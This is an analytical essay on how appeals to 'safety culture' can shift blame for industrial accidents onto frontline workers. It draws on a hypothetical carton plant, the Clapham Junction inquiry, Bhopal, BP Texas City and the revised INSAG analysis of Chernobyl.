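# Blaming frontline workers for organizational failures in the name of safety culture

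## What does it mean to blame the front line for an organization's failure?

After an accident, an organization has to explain why it happened. It can point to its own decisions about equipment, staffing and targets, or to the conduct and attitudes of the people doing the work at the time. Much of the argument over which explanation to prefer now involves "safety culture", the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety. Nuclear experts introduced the phrase in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident. By the time the sociologist Silbey (2009) reviewed the field in *Taming Prometheus*, it had become a common trope for explaining accidents and recommending improvements. Critics object that invoking safety culture can shift responsibility from the people who designed the work to the people who carried it out. They make a similar complaint about behaviour-based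 safety programmes, which observe workers, record their unsafe acts and give feedback or rewards.

A hypothetical packaging plant runs a machine that folds ten cartons a minute. About once an hour, a carton jams between two rollers. The rollers are behind a hinged guard with an interlock, a switch that cuts the power when the guard opens, so they stop before anyone can reach in. Clearing a jam this way takes six minutes, because the rollers have to run down and the machine then has to go through its start-up sequence. Managers have set a quota of 4,600 cartons per eight-hour shift. For months, operators have held a spare magnet against the interlock switch to keep the rollers turning with the guard open, and the shift supervisor knows. One afternoon an operator does this, reaches in for a stuck carton, and the rollers crush her hand.

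The machine would make 4,800 cartons in a shift if it never stopped. Eight six-minute jams reduce that by 480, to 4,320, and the operator can't make up the difference by being more careful. With the magnet, each jam takes one minute, and the shift's output is 4,720.

So the operator took a risk: she knew what the interlock was for, and she could have stopped the rollers and missed the quota. It is also true that the company ran a machine that could not meet its quota safely. People often argue after an accident as if one of these statements disproved the other, but European law has accepted both for decades. Under the European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), workers must refrain from "arbitrarily" disconnecting or removing safety devices, and yet their obligations "shall not affect the principle of the responsibility of the employer". (A lawyer could probably make something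 of "arbitrarily" on behalf of a worker whose quota all but required the magnet.)

British courts have dealt with similar accidents. In March 2024 an operator at a tissue factory in Blackburn asked a colleague to move a machine forward in short bursts while he pulled out jammed paper, and a roller crushed his hand. According to *Tissue manufacturer fined after worker injured hand unblocking machine* (2026), a notice from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the machines jammed two or three times a day. A risk assessment last reviewed in 2021 had called for formal operating procedures, but the company never acted on it. The court fined the company £60,000. Also in March 2024, a worker at a cable-drum factory in South Kirkby raised a guard, overrode an interlock and cleaned the moving rollers of a printing machine, which partly severed two of her fingers.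 According to HSE's *Manufacturer fined after employee’s fingers severed* (2026), investigators found that the interlock was easy to override and that the company had neither maintained the machine adequately nor trained its staff to use it. The court fined this company too.

### Basic terms

The operator in the packaging plant works at the sharp end, and the managers who set her quota work at the blunt end. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, take these terms from the psychologist James Reason. People at the sharp end, such as pilots and nurses, deal directly with the hazardous process. People at the blunt end, such as managers, designers and regulators, affect safety through the resources they provide and the constraints they set. A frontline worker is someone who directly operates a system or carries out the task, with little say over its design, budget or schedule.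 Most people at the sharp end are frontline workers, but a senior surgeon, who may have much say over the schedule, is not.

Cook and Woods find it unsurprising that frontline workers, the people at the "sharp end", get blamed. One of them is nearly always present when things go wrong, and is often formally responsible for keeping the system safe. Investigators also work backward from the injury until they reach a person whose action looks wrong in hindsight. They then find it hard to go further because they have few tools for reconstructing what that person saw and thought.

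Latent conditions are weaknesses that design or management created earlier and that stay dormant until other events expose them. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains that they can push people toward error, as the quota did, and can leave a lasting hole in the defences, such as a switch that any magnet can defeat. Reaching into the rollers was what Reason calls an active failure, an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the hazard. Nearly all accidents combine active failures with latent conditions. The decisions behind a latent condition need not have been mistakes at the time. A quota of 4,600 may have been sensible when the machine was new and hardly ever jammed.

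Safety professionals rank remedies in a hierarchy of controls, from removing a hazard (best) to relying on protective equipment and care (weakest). The levels below come from *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the examples are from the invented plant.

| Level | What it does | At the packaging plant |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard at its source | Rebuild the feed so that cartons do not jam and nobody reaches in |
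| Substitution | Replaces the source with something safer | Buy a stiffer board that does not catch in the rollers |
| Engineering controls | Keep the hazard away from the worker | Fit an interlock that a magnet cannot fool, and shorten the restart |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Lower the quota, slow the line, retrain the operators |
| Personal protective equipment | Shields the worker's body | Issue gloves, which would do little against rollers |

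Measures in the top three rows rank higher because they need little action from the worker. The plant had an engineering control, but it was a poor one by the CDC's criteria, under which a good control resists interference and does not make the work harder. The administrative row includes both lowering a quota, which inconveniences managers, and retraining, which falls on operators.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". INSAG explained that it had worded the definition carefully to cover structures as well as attitudes.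 It divided safety culture into a framework, for which management is responsible, and the response of staff at all levels to that framework. It wrote that high-level policies "condition individual behaviour" and advised that reward systems should not encourage high output at the expense of safety, which is hard to reconcile with the carton quota.

But INSAG also began its introduction by saying that practically every problem at a nuclear plant comes in some way from human error, and it called its section on individuals "especially important". A company can quote whichever part suits it. Later definitions have kept both parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 definition, which the National Academies quote, refers to a commitment by "leaders and individuals".

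Defenders of safety culture say its main purpose is to examine the organization. ICSI (2017), a French institute for industrial safety culture, recommends the approach as a way to avoid attributing behaviour only to individuals, because it directs attention to factors such as the clarity of procedures and the policy on sanctions. Reason (1997), in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, argued that shared practices shape an organization's culture more than shared values do, and that most effective remedies come from technical managers rather than psychologists. On that view, the packaging plant's culture consists largely of the quota, the unrepaired feed and the magnet everyone knew about.

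### Four acts that people run together

People arguing about blame tend to switch between four different acts without anybody noticing. Explaining an accident means working out what produced it. Finding fault means judging that someone fell short of what they owed to others, and punishing means imposing a penalty on them for it. Choosing what to change means deciding where money and effort will prevent the most harm.

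The magnet and the jam both explain the crushed hand, since the operator would have been unhurt if either had been absent. But explaining an accident does not establish fault, because a broken relay can also explain one, and a relay has no duties to anyone. Fault depends on what a person knew, what they controlled and how they behaved, and it comes in degrees. Someone who did something wrong can therefore still be scapegoated, which means being assigned more blame than their knowledge, control and conduct justify, so that others escape it.

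Even if a worker is blameworthy, punishing them needs further justification. The philosophers Brink and Nelkin (2024) note that it can be inappropriate to blame a blameworthy person, for instance because blame would be counterproductive or because the blamer is guilty of the same thing. The shift supervisor who watched the magnet go on for months is in a weak position to write the operator a warning letter. INSAG accepted discipline for gross negligence or repeated deficiency, but warned managers against applying sanctions in a way that leads people to conceal their errors.

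Aviation rules separate investigating an accident from assigning blame for it. *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes preventing further accidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts may still apportion blame or liability, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

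The packaging company could find the operator partly at fault and still spend its whole safety budget on the feed, because the next operator will face the same jam under the same quota. It could also find nobody at fault and decide that everyone needs training.

### A test for cultural explanations

Suppose the company's report puts the injury down to "a poor safety culture among operators" and recommends retraining, posters and a warning letter. Four questions help to tell whether an explanation of this kind shifts blame:

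1. Whose attitudes does it name?
2. Who controlled the conditions?
3. Does it lead to changes in design, or only in people?
4. Who pays?

The company's report names the operators' attitudes but not the supervisor's. In real factories that would often be a serious omission. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. Just over half (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, against 22.9% elsewhere, and the accident rate was 36.8%, against 17.9%. These are estimates from people who chose to answer, many of whom DGUV reached through trade fairs and social media. Badly designed machines might also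 explain the correlation, by leading workers to defeat guards and managers to tolerate it. Under either explanation, operators' attitudes are a small part of the cause.

Managers set the quota and tolerated the jams, and a designer chose the switch. The operator controlled whether to pick up the magnet. Cook observes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that organizations are ambiguous, often on purpose, about how production targets relate to acceptable risk, and that frontline workers resolve the ambiguity by acting. In hindsight, the action then looks like a "violation". Cook and Woods describe a similar trap at an American nuclear plant whose management demanded word-for-word compliance with written procedures after the Three Mile Island accident. The procedures had gaps and contradictions, so operators were in the wrong whether they departed from them or followed one that turned out to be inadequate.

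All three of the company's remedies target people. Hospitals produce reports like this too. *Our first review*, a study of official inquiries into serious incidents at Hong Kong's public hospitals, classed about 46% of the root causes as staff behaviour, such as lapses of concentration, and some inquiries identified no other kind of cause. The reviewers called such findings superficial. The percentage alone cannot show how many inquiries overlooked a design fault, but an inquiry that finds only inattention does not identify anything the hospital could redesign.

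The operator has already injured her hand, and the company's plan would also put the incident on her disciplinary record. The company would pay for some posters and a training day, which cost much less than a new feed or making 280 fewer cartons a shift. Reason remarked that separating a person's unsafe acts from institutional responsibility is clearly in the interests of managers. That doesn't prove bad faith in any particular case, but it is a reason to look harder at an explanation that saves money for the people who offer it.

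The report therefore shifts blame on all four counts. A different report might have found that the whole plant, from the production manager down, had come to accept the magnet as necessary to meet the quota. That explanation would also be cultural, but it would implicate managers as well as operators and point toward changes to the feed and the quota, at the company's expense.

Under this test, the worker can also be at fault. One operator might keep propping the guard open after two warnings because he finds it a nuisance, even though the quota is easy and the machine jams only once a month and restarts in seconds. Reason accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious, though he holds that the vast majority are not, and this one may be. It would be fair to explain the act by the man's attitude, and taking him off the machine would not make him a scapegoat, even if a better switch were still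 the more reliable fix. Of the four questions, the one about control of the conditions probably deserves the most weight, because only this operator's own choice kept him from working safely.

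## How does talk about culture come to point at the lowest-ranking workers?

The packaging company's report blamed "a poor safety culture among operators", and the words "among operators" placed the fault with the workers. Silbey argues that such wording is common because people who talk about safety culture tend to measure it through the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often "the lowest-level actors, with least authority". She doesn't think this is inevitable, since it depends a good deal on what people take "culture" to mean.

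### Three ideas of culture

Silbey finds three ideas of culture in the literature. The most common treats culture as a causal attitude: people's values about safety shape their behaviour, which prevents or produces accidents. Researchers who believe this need to measure those values, and they usually use a questionnaire. A questionnaire captures "safety climate", meaning people's perceptions at a particular moment, while culture is supposed to be something deeper that they share. Silbey finds that researchers routinely treat the two as the same, so culture becomes the extent to which individual answers agree.

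Other writers treat culture as engineered organization. They study "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, which run dangerous technology and are supposed to have very few accidents. They credit backup systems, local decision-making, constant training and a habit of attention they call mindfulness. This account focuses less on individuals, since much of it concerns how managers arrange the work. But anyone who wants other organizations to adopt the model has to specify it more and more exactly, and Silbey thinks the specification tends to return to mental habits that every member should have. When an organization with all the right features has an accident anyway, she writes, these writers either blame poor management or change the criteria for success.

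Her main evidence against them is Scott Sagan's 1993 study of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, so the system looked highly reliable. But Sagan found repeated near misses in previously classified files, along with rivalries between military groups that stopped people from sharing what had happened. A model that assumes each organization has one culture cannot account for these rivalries.

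Silbey herself favours the idea that culture is emergent and indeterminate. People make sense of events within a culture and remake it each day as they work, so no manager can install it. One of her examples is an oil leak that went on for 38 years under the Guadalupe Dunes in California. The responsible agencies expected sudden spills and had no category for a slow one, so they ignored it until oil appeared in the ocean. Then they treated it as an emergency, with methods that did not suit it. A questionnaire about attitudes probably could not have traced this failure to any particular person.

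According to Silbey, the two more popular ideas leave out power. Their proponents notice that managers have more authority and recommend using it to change the organization from the top down, but they pay much less attention to how little authority everyone else has. If leaders order the programme and consultants design it, the workers below are the ones left to be changed. Silbey adds that these workers often have critical information about hazards but can't persuade their superiors to believe it.

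*Setting culture apart* (Myers, Nyce and Dekker, 2014) gives an example from surgery. Some hospitals train junior staff to question the attending surgeon when they see something wrong, and train surgeons to accept it. After the course, surgical residents still need letters of recommendation from senior surgeons to advance in the profession. The hospital has asked residents to be braver without removing their reason for keeping quiet.

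### From a low score to a poster

Blame can move down an organization without anybody intending it. Suppose the packaging plant employs 120 operators and eight managers, and a consultant gives all of them a questionnaire scored from one (worst) to five (best). One item is "I never bypass a guard to keep the line moving." The operators answer honestly and average 2.8. The managers, who never work on the line, average 4.5. The plant's overall score is 2.9, and the consultant reports a weak safety culture.

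The operators' answers described fairly accurately a machine that jams and a quota set as if it didn't. Once the consultant has averaged the answers, they seem to describe the operators' attitudes instead. If every operator's score rose by half a point, the plant's score would rise to about 3.4. Because there are only eight managers, the same improvement among them would add just 0.03, so a company that wants a higher score will train the operators.

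So the company runs a campaign with workshops and posters. A year later, the operators know which answer the company wants, and the score is 3.4. The company still has no budget for a new feed. The operators may have learned on the training day to give false answers, but nobody else has lied at any stage.

A competent consultant would report managers and operators separately, and might decide that the gap between 2.8 and 4.5 was the main finding. Silbey explains how surveys can end up blaming the lowest-ranking workers and why preventing this takes some effort, but she doesn't measure how often it happens.

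### Responsibilization

Silbey connects this tendency to a larger change that she calls "responsibilization", a term she takes from the sociologist Ronen Shamir. It means getting people to see it as their own job to manage a risk that an employer, an insurer or the state used to carry. For example, a firm responsibilizes its staff when it replaces its injury compensation scheme with a course on how to look after themselves.

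Silbey's history begins in the nineteenth century, when the law placed the cost of an accident on whoever had been imprudent. Over the next hundred years, workers' compensation, safety regulation, insurance, trade unions and lawsuits spread that cost across firms and society, and gave powerful organizations a reason to prevent accidents. Fire insurers, for instance, founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment because they paid for fire damage. From the 1980s, she argues, the United States dismantled much of this system. Governments deregulated, union membership fell, federal judges became less sympathetic to shared responsibility for risk, and insurers earned more of their profit from financial markets. Talk of safety culture flourished as these protections weakened.

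She calls the relationship an "elective affinity", Max Weber's term for things that vary together without necessarily causing one another, and says that people can promote safety culture without intending to promote deregulation.

As evidence for the timing, Silbey searched three databases (LexisNexis, JSTOR and Engineering Village) for articles that used "safety culture" or close variants. She found more than 2,250 from 2000 to 2007 (about 280 a year), 570 from the decade before (57 a year), and none from before 1980. But the count includes critics as well as enthusiasts, and Silbey gives no figure for how much the databases grew. The count also doesn't show whom the articles blamed. She accepts that one has to look at what people meant by the phrase.

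The origins of the idea also fit her history rather awkwardly. INSAG, which made the term famous, advises an intergovernmental agency, and it was responding to an accident at a state-owned plant in the Soviet Union, where nobody had been deregulating. One of the early American adopters, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was itself a regulator. An affinity can exist despite exceptions like these, but that also makes it very hard to refute, so I don't think the account of how surveys shift attention should rest on it.

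### What the Clapham Junction inquiry recommended

On 12 December 1988 a commuter train hit the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in south London and then struck a third. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. Silbey cites the inquiry that followed as an early example of culture talk going wrong. She says the judge aimed his recommendations for improving safety culture at "the laborers" and not at management or communication within the hierarchy. As evidence, she quotes a call for "radical improvements in recruiting and training and an end to excessive overtime".

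The inquiry report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), contradicts her, although it begins with a worker. Two weeks before the accident, a signalling technician, Mr Hemingway, had left an old wire loose and uninsulated while rewiring a relay room. The wire touched a terminal and fed current to a signal, which then failed to turn red behind a train. Hemingway accepted responsibility and offered no excuse.

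Hidden also found that some of Hemingway's errors were long-standing habits that his supervisors had never corrected. British Rail's own lawyer told Hidden that the blame for those habits "lies with British Rail". Other errors were out of character, and Hidden attributed them to constant weekend work. Hemingway had taken one day off in thirteen weeks, and managers knew that such overtime was common. A colleague should have caught the mistake by independently counting the wires, but he didn't count them. Many testers believed the instruction requiring the count was not yet in force.

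Hidden criticized eleven people by name, from Hemingway up to the head of the regional signalling department. After a series of signalling failures in 1985, the department head had recognized that the region needed trained testers. He asked for places on British Rail's testing courses, but the school refused for lack of resources. He then set up a regional team to do the training, but it trained nobody in just under two years. Hidden concluded that management at all levels of the department had "failed abysmally".

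His recommendations fit Silbey's account even less well. He put overtime and recruitment under a heading about underlying causes "within Management", and told British Rail to monitor the overtime. Eighteen other recommendations come under improving safety culture. They include independent audits, outside consultants to look at communication up and down the organization, radios in drivers' cabs, automatic train protection (equipment that stops a train if the driver passes a red signal) and a review of how the railway decided which safety projects to fund. Only three deal directly with the daily work of drivers or installers, and one requires managers to tell drivers what came of the faults they reported. British Rail accepted every recommendation that applied to it, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1990).

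Silbey may never have used the report. She credits her quotation to a newspaper article from 1986, two years before the crash. Her bibliography also lists a 1989 Associated Press story about the inquiry, which is a more likely source.

Her suspicion still has some merit. Hemingway worked weekends partly because he enjoyed seeing a job finished and partly for the money. Capping overtime is a remedy addressed to managers, but it reduces the income of a technician like him unless his basic pay goes up, and Hidden declined to say what railway staff should earn.

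Hidden's use of "culture" also protected senior people without accusing junior ones of anything, an effect Silbey does not discuss. Hidden criticized people by name no higher than the top of the signalling department, though he found serious faults above that level. The railway had taken six years to approve an essential resignalling project and had reorganized the department four times in seven years. He wrote that these problems were "historic to the railway culture" and not the fault of any one person. He may have been right, but he named the technician and his supervisor while attributing the failings of the people who ran the railway to its history.

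Inspectors still describe such accidents at the level of both the workers and the organization. In 2017 a train collided with other rolling stock at London Waterloo after faulty signalling work. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, identified weak management of staff competence at Network Rail and some of its contractors, and warned that the railway might be forgetting the lessons of Clapham. Its first recommendation, addressed to Network Rail, asked for better knowledge and attitudes.

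### Bhopal, and a leak in West Virginia

The words "safety culture" appeared in the press two years before nuclear experts gave them a technical meaning. In December 1984 methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Within days John Holtzman, a spokesman for the American chemical manufacturers' association, spoke of differences in "safety culture" between countries. Silbey quotes him as saying that Americans had "a certain sense of safety", as their seat-belt campaigns showed, and that it was difficult to enforce this on a country that seemed "willing to take risks in exchange for speedy technological advance".

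Holtzman blamed a nation rather than the operators on shift, but the effect was similar. The claim that Indians cared less about safety made the American company's design and supervision seem less important. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bhopal tragedy resounds for other multinationals* (1984) reported a more practical response from a Brazilian state government, which had refused to unload or transport methyl isocyanate at all.

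Eight months later, Union Carbide had a leak at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, which the company blamed on a valve. A cloud of aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient, spread over nearby towns. It injured six employees, and almost 200 residents sought treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scores Hurt by Leaking Chemicals*.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened a partial inspection the day after the leak and initially cited six violations, according to its *Inspection Detail*. In September it began inspecting the whole site, which led it to allege 221 violations and propose a penalty of $1,377,700, in what it called the largest enforcement action in its history. Union Carbide contested the charges. In 1987 it settled them, along with 335 more from a second West Virginia plant, for $408,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide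 to Pay $408,500 Fine to Settle Health, Safety Violations* (1987). That was well under a third of what OSHA had originally sought for the two plants.

Silbey takes the Institute leak as proof that national culture could not explain Bhopal. She is roughly right, but she goes too far in calling the two accidents similar. Coppock points out in *Communicating Corporate Disaster* that the Institute leak created far less hazard. The leak still shows that an American workforce and a "sense of safety" were not enough to keep a Union Carbide plant in order, even if it can't show that the two plants were equally dangerous. Silbey also notes that OSHA had earlier declared the Institute plant to be in good condition, and that nobody thought of lax inspection as part of anyone's safety culture.

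### Culture as a charge against managers

Defenders of the concept can reply that its official definitions put the duty on managers. INSAG made managers responsible for the framework, and its revised Chernobyl analysis of 1992 extended the term to designers and regulators. In a 1989 statement that Silbey quotes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that plant management has a "duty and obligation" to foster a safety culture. On this reading, a company that responds to an accident by retraining its operators has misapplied the concept.

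Investigators have sometimes used talk about culture to criticize the people at the top. In March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel examined the company's American refineries and, by Silbey's count, used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages. It said that BP's leaders had failed to make process safety a core value. Process safety concerns how a plant is designed, maintained and managed, rather than personal accidents such as slips and falls. BP had judged its safety largely by its rate of personal injuries, which was improving, and so believed that it was also dealing with the larger risk of a process accident.

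BP listed worker fatigue among the root causes of the accident, while the panel traced that fatigue to management's policy of meeting production needs with routine overtime instead of hiring more people. Silbey criticizes BP for a shallow idea of safety culture that focused on individual actions, and credits the panel with exposing the mistake. In this case, the panel held the board responsible even though it used the phrase 390 times.

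### Norms that workers make for themselves

*A safety counterculture challenge to a "safety climate"* (Walker, 2010) describes a workplace that did not seem to become more dangerous when its frontline workers ignored the official safety programme. One would expect more danger if the attitudes of such workers were usually the weak point. Walker spent two years as a temporary worker at a huge grain plant in the American Midwest and interviewed all seven of its permanent manual workers. At least once a month, "Lonnie the safety man" came from headquarters to give a talk. The men ridiculed him, yet the corridor outside their lunchroom was lined with safety awards.

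Walker argues that the men kept themselves safe by following their own rules. They considered wedding rings a serious hazard, because machinery can crimp a ring onto the finger. They refused to clean small metal parts on a powered wire wheel, although it was meant for that, because it could snatch a part and throw it. They cared much less about hard hats, which they thought would do little in an accident big enough to kill someone. Walker cites similar findings about electrical linemen, who sometimes leave out a required safety device because it clutters the workspace or because using it means trusting equipment they can't check.

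The awards are poor evidence, however, because Walker says that nobody reported minor injuries, which the men saw as a natural part of the job, and that this explains the paperwork behind the plant's record. In 1988 a heavy lever shattered a man's arm on top of a 23-metre tank, and he had to climb down alone. Walker may be right that the man's calmness saved him, but a guard on the lever might have prevented the injury. Walker doesn't claim that his findings apply to other workplaces.

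The men were also surprisingly ready to blame themselves. One told Walker that the job "can be as safe as you make it". He gave the example of fitting parts inside a conveyor while another man had to run machinery right beside them, so that one false move would have turned them into "ground meat". That danger arose because somebody had arranged for both jobs to be done at once. Walker thinks the men's belief in their own control was partly an illusion, but a useful one because it kept them alert. The belief also looks a lot like responsibilization, although the men didn't need a consultant to teach it to them.

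The study gives limited support to both sides. It counts against the assumption that workers need managers to make them care about safety. It also suggests that a real, shared culture among workers can hide injuries and make a dangerous arrangement seem like a test of personal skill.

### Is the concept at fault?

Talk about safety culture comes to blame the lowest-ranking workers mostly because of how people use the term. The term itself doesn't force blame downward, since Holtzman used it to criticize a country and the Texas City panel used it to criticize a board of directors. Whoever commissions the inquiry and decides what to measure has more influence over who is blamed than the term does.

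But the concept is easy to misuse. Myers and his colleagues object to the popular definition of culture as "the way we do things around here" because it covers beliefs, behaviour, job hierarchies and even technology. If the quota and the operators' attitude to it are both "culture", nobody can ask which led to the crushed hand. A manager can then sincerely announce a cultural problem and fix whichever part is cheapest. Myers and his colleagues would use the word only for beliefs and meanings, and discuss power and structure separately. A company would then at least have to say whether it planned to change the quota or the operators' attitude to it.

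It is unclear how often the blame falls on the lowest-ranking workers. Silbey says "often", but her publication count can't establish that, and the Clapham inquiry is a counterexample. To find out, someone would have to take a large sample of accident reports that mention safety culture and record the rank of the people whose conduct each report is meant to change.

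## What did the revised Chernobyl analysis change, and what did it leave in place?

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded while staff were running an electrical test. INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, has explained the accident twice. Its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) traced the root cause to the "human element" and called for a "safety culture". *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) withdrew several charges against the operators and put far more weight on the reactor's design, but it did not clear the operators of all blame.

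### Why pressing the shutdown button could raise the power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium nuclei release neutrons that split further nuclei. Engineers describe its state by its "reactivity". At zero reactivity the power holds steady, above zero it climbs and below zero it falls. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and water ran through some 1,700 channels to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, but the graphite went on slowing them as before. More steam therefore meant more reactivity, which meant more power and still more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a steam bubble. (In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so boiling tends to damp the reaction.)

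Hotter fuel reduces reactivity, which counteracts the effect of steam. According to INSAG-1, the fuel effect was larger at full power, but the steam effect was larger below about 20% of full power. The test took place at 200 megawatts (MW) of heat, about 6% of the reactor's full power of 3,200 MW.

The steam effect also grew as the fuel aged. Losing all the water would have made the reaction die down in a core of fresh fuel, but with fuel as old as the plant normally used, it would have raised reactivity by four to five times β. β is the small share of neutrons that emerge late, which gives people and machines time to respond. A gain of more than one β lets the power multiply within a fraction of a second. INSAG-7 notes that the design documents had described the void coefficient as negative, meaning that steam would reduce reactivity.

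Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods, most of which entered the core from above. The upper part of a typical rod absorbed neutrons, and 4.5 metres of graphite hung below it to keep water out of the channel when an operator raised the absorber. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

When someone pressed the emergency button, the control rods started down at 0.4 metres a second. The reaction slowed at the top of the core as the absorbers moved in, but it sped up at the bottom, where graphite pushed out water, which absorbs more neutrons. Engineers call this a "positive scram", a scram being an emergency shutdown. The graphite took about three seconds to clear the water, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

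The effect was dangerous when nearly all the rods were fully raised and came down together. A partly inserted rod already has its absorber where it can slow the reaction at once. Operators therefore had to watch the "operating reactivity margin", roughly the amount of absorber still in the core, which they counted in rods. A Soviet commission's report, annexed to INSAG-7, cited calculations of the emergency button's effect at different margins. At about 30 rods, the button cut reactivity strongly. At 15, it cut reactivity by less than one β in the first six seconds. At seven, close to the margin of about eight rods on the night of the accident, reactivity rose for the first eight seconds.

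The staff wanted to find out whether a turbine that had lost its steam would spin long enough to power pumps until the diesel generators took over. They planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 MW. On the afternoon of 25 April, the controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to wait, which kept the reactor at half power for another nine hours. After a cut in power, a by-product called xenon builds up and absorbs neutrons, and operators have to raise control rods to compensate. At 00:28 the power dropped to about 30 MW. The operators raised more rods, brought the power back to 200 MW and started the test at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 the reactor operator pressed the emergency button. Alarms for high and fast-rising power went off three seconds later, and within about ten seconds the reactor was destroyed.

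### What INSAG heard in Vienna

INSAG based its 1986 report on a Soviet account of the accident, not on its own investigation. A delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented that account to more than 500 experts in Vienna in late August, and INSAG wrote its report in the week that followed. INSAG praised the presentation as "frank and open" but warned that a report written so quickly would probably turn out to be wrong in some details.

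In the Soviet account, the operators broke one rule after another until the reactor was unstable. The test then slowed the pumps, the water boiled faster and the power began to climb at about 01:23:30. The shift foreman ordered a shutdown ten seconds later, but it was too late. INSAG-1 attributed the disaster to the reactor's behaviour at low power combined with a "series of wilful violations of procedure" by the operators.

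INSAG criticized the reactor's design in 1986. It thought the shutdown system was too slow, and its first recommendation was that designers should make plants as invulnerable to operator error as possible. But the Soviet delegation hadn't told INSAG about the problem with the control rods. INSAG wrote in 1992 that its first report would certainly have been different if it had known.

The defect in the rods changes the order of cause and effect. In the original Soviet account, operators pressed the shutdown button in a failed attempt to stop the accident. The later Soviet commission found nothing in the plant's records before 01:23:40 that called for anyone to intervene, and concluded that pressing the button started the accident. INSAG was more cautious, writing that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor" and that nobody might ever know for certain. There was some reason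 for caution, because the institute that had designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and looked for some further cause. The commission rejected that conclusion, arguing that small changes in the assumed starting conditions made a large difference to the result, but it had no complete model of its own.

### Five charges against the operators

The table compares five of the charges from 1986 with what INSAG and the Soviet commission had concluded by 1992.

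| Charge in 1986 | Was there a rule against it? | Did the staff break it? | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | No; the limit came in after the accident | No, though they departed from the test programme | Yes; steam had a stronger effect at low power |
| Letting the power fall to 30 MW | The rules on what to do next contradicted each other | Unclear | Yes; recovering from it left too few rods in the core |
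| Switching off the emergency cooling | One rule required it; another let the chief engineer switch it off | INSAG says no, the commission says yes | No |
| Blocking the turbine trip | No; the procedures called for it at low power | No | Probably not; the trip would have dropped the same rods |
| Running with too low a margin | Yes; a minimum of 15 rods | Yes | Yes, and for a reason nobody had told the staff |

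No rule prohibited running the reactor below 700 MW. INSAG had based its claim that one existed on remarks Soviet experts made in the week after the Vienna meeting. The plant's procedures required staff to reduce power to 200 or 300 MW after certain grid disturbances, with no limit on how long they could stay there. INSAG could no longer blame anyone for breaking such a rule, though it thought there should have been one.

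INSAG could still object that the staff had planned the test for at least 700 MW and then run it at 200. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room that night. In a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, he wrote that he had chosen 700 MW only because he expected to check some safety valves in the same session, which needed a lot of steam. He said that after the power dropped, he settled for 200 MW because it was enough for the test. INSAG believed that the operators had been unable to get any higher. Dyatlov's account makes the staff look more in control of the reactor, but it also makes their departure from the programme look more deliberate.

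INSAG-1 had blamed the fall to 30 MW on an operator's failure to enter a command to hold the power steady while he switched between two automatic control systems. In 1992 INSAG wrote that there seemed to have been no operator error "as such". The Soviet commission was less clear, writing in one passage that the engineer had been too slow to correct an imbalance in the controls, and in another that an automatic regulator had switched off for an unknown reason.

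The staff's next actions probably mattered more. The commission thought that the drop in power and the recovery were largely to blame for the scale of the disaster, because together they left the core in a state that nobody could control. Whether the recovery broke a rule depends on what counts as a shutdown. The staff needed a margin of 30 rods to raise the power again after a "short term shutdown", but could raise it immediately after a "partial" reduction. The procedures defined a shutdown as a reduction of power to zero, but did not specify whether this meant neutron power or thermal power. The instrument that counted neutrons had shown zero for about five minutes, while the reactor was still giving off some 30 MW of heat. The operators had to interpret the rule in the middle of the night, and the commission could not decide whether they had broken it.

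The Soviet commission was harder on the staff than INSAG was on only one charge, switching off the emergency cooling system. INSAG accepted that the chief engineer could authorize this and had done so for the test. The commission counted it as a violation, citing another section of the procedures that required the staff to keep the system ready. Both agreed that switching it off made no difference to the accident, but INSAG objected that the system stayed off for about 11 hours, far longer than the test needed.

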